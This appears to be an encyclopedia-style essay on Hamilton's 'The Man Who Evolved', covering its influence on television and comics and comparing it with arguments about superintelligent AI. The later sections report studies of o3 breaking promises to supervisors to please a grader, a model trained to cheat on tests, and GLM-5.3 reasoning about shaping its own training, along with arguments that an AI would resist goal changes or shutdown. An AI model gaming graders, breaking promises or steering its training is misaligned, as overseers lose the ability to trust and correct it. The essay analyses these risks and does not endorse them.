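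The complaint is right about Pollard's intelligence, because the only thing he works out in front of the reader is how to make gold. Daniel Keyes avoided this problem in "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), where a man of very low intelligence records his own rise and fall in a diary, so the reader can watch his mind improve. Hamilton's reader sees Pollard only from the outside, as Wright does. But the speeches work well for showing the change in Pollard's values. The reader has to hear Pollard justify himself, sounding quite reasonable each time, to notice that his justifications no longer agree with one another. If Hamilton had spent several hundred pages on stage 3, Pollard would probably have become an ordinary world-conquering villain.

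Not everyone shared Asimov's enthusiasm. The Asimov Reviews page on *Before the Golden Age* calls the anthology nearly perfect except that "the stories stink", and Hamilton's are not among its few exceptions. In a much more favorable 2026 review of the anthology for SFcrowsnest, Eamonn Murphy admires the drama of "The Man Who Evolved" and calls it the forerunner of all the comic-book plots in which someone mutates into a big-brained human of the far future.

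### Television and comics

The strongest evidence of Hamilton's influence comes from television. In "The Sixth Finger", a 1963 episode of the American series *The Outer Limits*, a scientist speeds up the evolution of a Welsh miner, whose head swells and who grows an extra finger on each hand. The miner sets out to destroy his village, then gives up the idea because he has evolved beyond hatred and the desire for power. Pollard makes the same change between stage 3 and stage 4. In the broadcast version, the miner's girlfriend runs the machine backwards and makes him human again. David Schow reports in *The Outer Limits Companion* that the script originally ended as Hamilton's story does, but later revisions changed the ending.

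Large heads aren't evidence of borrowing, because Wells had made the idea widely available in 1893. A superman who loses interest in tyranny and then collapses into protoplasm is much rarer. By 1963 the story had appeared in two magazines and two books, so the scriptwriter could easily have come across it. Schow's report makes borrowing likely, though two writers could have thought of the same ending. An episode of the 1990s cartoon *Mighty Max*, "Zygote Music", shares another distinctive plot point with the story. Its heroes defeat an evolved scientist by evolving him further, until he no longer wants what he was fighting for, as Wright does with Pollard at stage 3.

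The evidence that Hamilton's story influenced comics is mostly circumstantial. Hector Hammond, a DC Comics villain who first appeared in *Green Lantern* in 1961, uses a strange meteor to speed up evolution and ends up with a gigantic head, great mental powers and a body he cannot move. That is close to Hamilton's idea, and people at DC certainly had the chance to know it. Weisinger, who reprinted the story in 1940, went on to edit the Superman comics, and Hamilton wrote for him. Julius Schwartz, the editor of *Green Lantern*, read *Wonder Stories* as a teenager, and its August 1931 issue printed a question he had sent in. None of this shows that anyone had Pollard in mind when creating Hammond.

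Marvel's MODOK, from 1967, is less closely connected to Hamilton. A criminal organization of scientists turns one of its technicians into an enormous head in a flying chair to serve as a living computer, and he kills his makers and takes over. Murphy notes that MODOK's creators, Stan Lee and Jack Kirby, were about Asimov's age and grew up on the same magazines. But the likeness hardly goes beyond the head, since MODOK does not pass through a series of stages or lose interest in power.

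## The story compared with arguments about superintelligent AI, 1965 to 2026

The superior mind in *The Man Who Evolved* is a man, and the story's only machine is a ray projector with an on-off switch. No prominent writer on the dangers of AI seems to have cited the story, so any comparison rests on resemblance rather than influence. Still, Pollard has opinions on several questions those writers argue about, such as whether a very intelligent being would leave people alone.

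### Whether intelligence changes what a mind wants

The stage 4 brain says it no longer wants to rule humans because its mind has "grown infinitely greater", and the stage 5 brain says it has no ambition because it is "pure intelligence". Both treat values as a result of intelligence and expect every human who evolves that far to turn out the same way.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that no such link exists. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing disease. The name comes from geometry. Intelligence and goals are two axes at right angles, and a possible mind can sit nearly anywhere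 on the graph. There are a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be less intelligent might not remain highly intelligent for long.

The opposite view, that greater understanding makes people more moral, is much older. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that people do wrong only because they do not know what is good. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go, until they see that their own interests matter no more than anyone else's. If this view is right, a superintelligence should be kinder than we are.

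Bostrom's answer allows that moral facts may exist. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he never minds pain that will occur on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still plan brilliantly and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, a mind could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty lets a fully rational being grasp morality, or it could grasp morality but have a stronger desire that overrides it.

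This reply shows only which minds are possible. Someone could accept it and still expect the AI systems people actually build to turn out decent, because their builders want them to. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong tried to bring the thesis closer to practice by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist in our universe. His argument still doesn't show how likely any particular goal is.

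Pollard's case doesn't support the optimists, because he is kindest before the experiment begins. At stage 3 he still remembers his ambition to benefit humanity but isn't moved by it. This fits David Hume's view that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But Pollard doesn't illustrate orthogonality either. Hamilton gives each level of intelligence its own set of values, whereas on Bostrom's view a being with the stage 3 brain could have kept Pollard's good intentions.

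Another passage in Bostrom's paper is closer to Pollard's case. Bostrom writes that if engineers copied a human brain into a computer, the copy might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them as it grew more intelligent, but that enhancement might also corrupt them. Something similar happens to Pollard. The rays rebuild his brain and shrivel his body as they make him more intelligent, so nobody could tell which of these changes ended his friendships.

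Pollard's motives also remain recognizably human for a long time. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on pulp covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a giant insect would be attracted to human women. Human motives are easier to justify in Hamilton's story, because Pollard began as a man and could have kept his contempt and pride as he evolved. An AI would not necessarily have either trait.

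### Training and the taste for a high score

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report that the apparent priorities of OpenAI's model o3 shifted as it became more capable. OpenAI trained o3 partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers examined versions saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training, to learn whether the model did what its developers intended or what it predicted the grader would reward. When the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves the same way in either case, so its behavior doesn't reveal which aim it is following. Wright and Dutton have the same difficulty judging Pollard's motives at stage 1.

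The researchers separated the two motives by changing the model's beliefs. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Telling the model this in its instructions might not have worked, because a capable model may suspect a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

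A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The late version was also more capable, so these numbers alone cannot separate the effect of the training from that of greater ability. Two other results point to the training. In similar tests on coding style, Højmark and colleagues found that the model's readiness to side with one authority over another changed comparatively little over the same run when neither authority was the grader. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, a separate OpenAI model, and found that its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 points before training that taught it to cheat on tests to 86 afterwards. Their explanation is that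 working out what the grader wants helps in many kinds of task, so more training strengthens the habit. They also expect ability to matter, since a model that understands its situation better can discover this strategy sooner.

Pollard has no grader, and nothing rewards him for despising his friends. Hamilton offers no cause for the change except evolution itself. The o3 result is therefore a poor match for the idea that greater intelligence makes a mind cold, but a good match for the simpler idea that a process meant to improve a mind can also change its aims.

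### Whether a mind would let its goals change

Pollard lets the rays change his aims without a struggle. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that an advanced AI would resist such a change. Protecting its own goals is one of several tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteract them. An agent chooses actions by how well they would serve its present goals. If it changed those goals, its future self would work for something else, so by its present standards the change is nearly always a mistake. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If somebody altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy books instead of collecting them, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent the alteration.

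Bostrom thinks this motive may be more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any one copy as long as something with the same goals carries on.

When Pollard steps into the cube after dinner, he is in the position of the book-lover. Three exposures later, a creature with his memories plans to own the people he meant to help. The stage 3 head then makes the same mistake. It has a plan for the earth but risks another exposure, which removes its wish to carry the plan out. An agent of the kind Omohundro describes would have refused to go back into the cube, or would first have made sure that the next form would share its aims. Wright's appeal to Pollard's curiosity works only because Pollard is so careless about his own goals.

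One could defend Pollard by supposing that curiosity was his real final goal all along. On this reading, he keeps that goal through five exposures and loses it only at the sixth, a loss he did not foresee. This makes his conduct more consistent, but it also means he never cared about humanity as much as he told his friends.

A better defence is that people often let their values drift. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not much like children but decides to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. Most people would not call that irrational. But prospective parents know roughly what they will come to value and can ask people who already have children, while Pollard has no one to ask because nobody has been through his cube. Bostrom also says that an agent might deliberately change its goals, for instance to make itself trustworthy to a partner who can inspect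 them. Pollard has no such partner, and the change makes him less trustworthy.

In 2026 a language model showed signs of thinking about this problem. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports findings from records of routine tests on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Although the tests did not mention training or future models, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its developers might train on its answers, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes also considered what kind of agent to be in future, and took that into account in its decisions.

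The model seemed to think its developers shared the goals it was protecting. The worry is that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that training didn't change its goals, and pursue them afterwards. Reasoning this way would have protected Pollard's good intentions before the first exposure, but at stage 3 it would have protected his plan to own the earth.

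The evidence is limited because GLM-5.3 reasoned like this only occasionally, and because thinking about how training might change a model is much easier than controlling the result. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of efforts to please graders during training, which would give it a more ordinary origin than the argument about book-burning. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, an essay on the website LessWrong, adds that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves. Pollard's stage 3 head, by contrast, disowns the man who entered the cube.

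### Whether an indifferent mind is safe

The stage 4 brain offers its anthill comparison as a reassurance. Stephen Hawking used a similar comparison as a warning. He said in a 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session that the real risk from AI was competence rather than malice. Few people hate ants, he said, but somebody in charge of a hydroelectric scheme will still flood an anthill that lies in the way. There is no sign that he knew Hamilton's story.

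Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means, including survival, better technology and more resources. His example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It is not hostile to anyone, but more computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to take whatever matter and energy it can get and to remove anyone who might switch it off. Giving an agent a modest goal does not necessarily prevent this. An agent whose goal was to make exactly thirty-two paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check repeatedly that it had counted correctly. An agent that cared only about its home planet might still gather material from other stars to defend it.

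These tendencies do not require ambition. Omohundro called them "drives", but Bostrom objects that the word suggests an inner urge. People do not have a drive to file their tax returns, but most file them because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want. The stage 5 brain argues that it is harmless because it lacks ambition and pride. On Bostrom's argument, curiosity alone could lead it to seek the same resources that an ambitious mind would want.

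Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems through training without choosing their goals in detail. A superintelligence made this way would probably want strange things that it could get more efficiently without people. It would then kill everyone as a side effect of its projects, or to stop us from building a rival.

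Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that a superintelligent mind which places no value on humans would have no reason to spare the earth, even if doing so meant giving up very little. He was answering the objection that the universe is large and that our planet intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, which a mind able to use the whole sun would hardly miss. His argument is sound for a perfectly indifferent mind but weaker for one with even a slight concern for people. Whether training would produce such a concern is a large part of his disagreement with less pessimistic researchers.

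Hamilton's brains escape the difficulty partly because the story ignores their need for resources. Instrumental convergence depends on scarcity, since an agent competes with others only for things it needs and cannot get freely. The stage 5 brain claims to feed on pure energy and never mentions needing a supply of anything, whereas real computers need electricity, chips and land. The brain also expects the great brains of the future to spread to the systems of other stars, but doesn't consider what they might do to anyone already there. It lies in the cube for only a few minutes before the next exposure, so the story never shows what its indifference would have led to.

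### Whether a curious mind would spare us

In 2023, while starting the AI company xAI, Elon Musk said that it would try to build a "maximally curious" AI. He suggested that this kind of curiosity would make an AI safe, because an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, who are an interesting part of it.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in July 2023 in "Contra the xAI Alignment Plan". He liked the idea but thought it would not work, because nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goal they have chosen. He also thought it would be bad if it did work. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he pointed out, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. An AI might enjoy watching people flourish for a while, but once it had learned what it could from that, it would want to try something else.

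Musk has kept the idea and added to it. In a November 2025 interview he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three things that matter most in an AI. An AI that cared about beauty might have another reason to preserve us, but only if it found us beautiful.

Both sides can cite Pollard. Curiosity makes him dangerous at stage 3. At stage 5 it is all he has left, but it threatens nobody because he can now satisfy it without experimenting on anyone else, not because he has become any kinder.

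The story gives less support to Musk's assumption that a superior mind would find us interesting. Pollard's later forms boast to Wright and Dutton, threaten them and answer their questions, but show no wish to learn anything from them. Perhaps Pollard thinks he already understands humans because he has been one. Olaf Stapledon's Great Brains are interested in humans, but they study them by experimenting on captives. Bostrom lists curiosity among the traits that people associate with wisdom but should not expect a superintelligence to have automatically. In Hamilton's story, curiosity is the last human desire to disappear.

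### A steady rate and a man at the switch

Pollard changes quickly, but his rate of change never rises. In a 1965 paper on what he called ultraintelligent machines, the British mathematician I. J. Good described growth that would speed up. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point.

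Hamilton had everything he needed to make this argument in 1931. At stage 1 Pollard says he could solve in minutes the problems that had taken him years, and the ray projector was one of those problems, but he never tries to improve it. Suppose each new Pollard had rebuilt the projector to work twice as fast, and ignore the time spent rebuilding. The exposures would have lasted fifteen minutes, then seven and a half, then three and three-quarters, halving each time. All six would have taken just under thirty minutes instead of ninety, and the total would have stayed under thirty however many more followed.

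The example also shows where Good's argument can be challenged. The times add up to a finite total because each step takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Good took it for granted that gains in intelligence would more than make up for any increase in the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If they only just make up for it, the steps will all take equally long, as Pollard's do. If difficulty grows faster than intelligence, progress will slow down.

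AI now helps to build AI, though people still take part. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) mentions findings by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says that models cannot yet build their successors on their own but may soon be able to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he therefore calls for legal speed limits on self-improvement but opposes a general halt. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next. This wait resembles the intervals between Pollard's exposures, when the rays are off and Wright could refuse to go on.

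Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such waits to an existing forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. The delays are short because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In the story, by contrast, Pollard stops evolving completely whenever Wright turns off the rays. But by the second pause, Pollard is threatening to kill Wright if he doesn't turn them back on.
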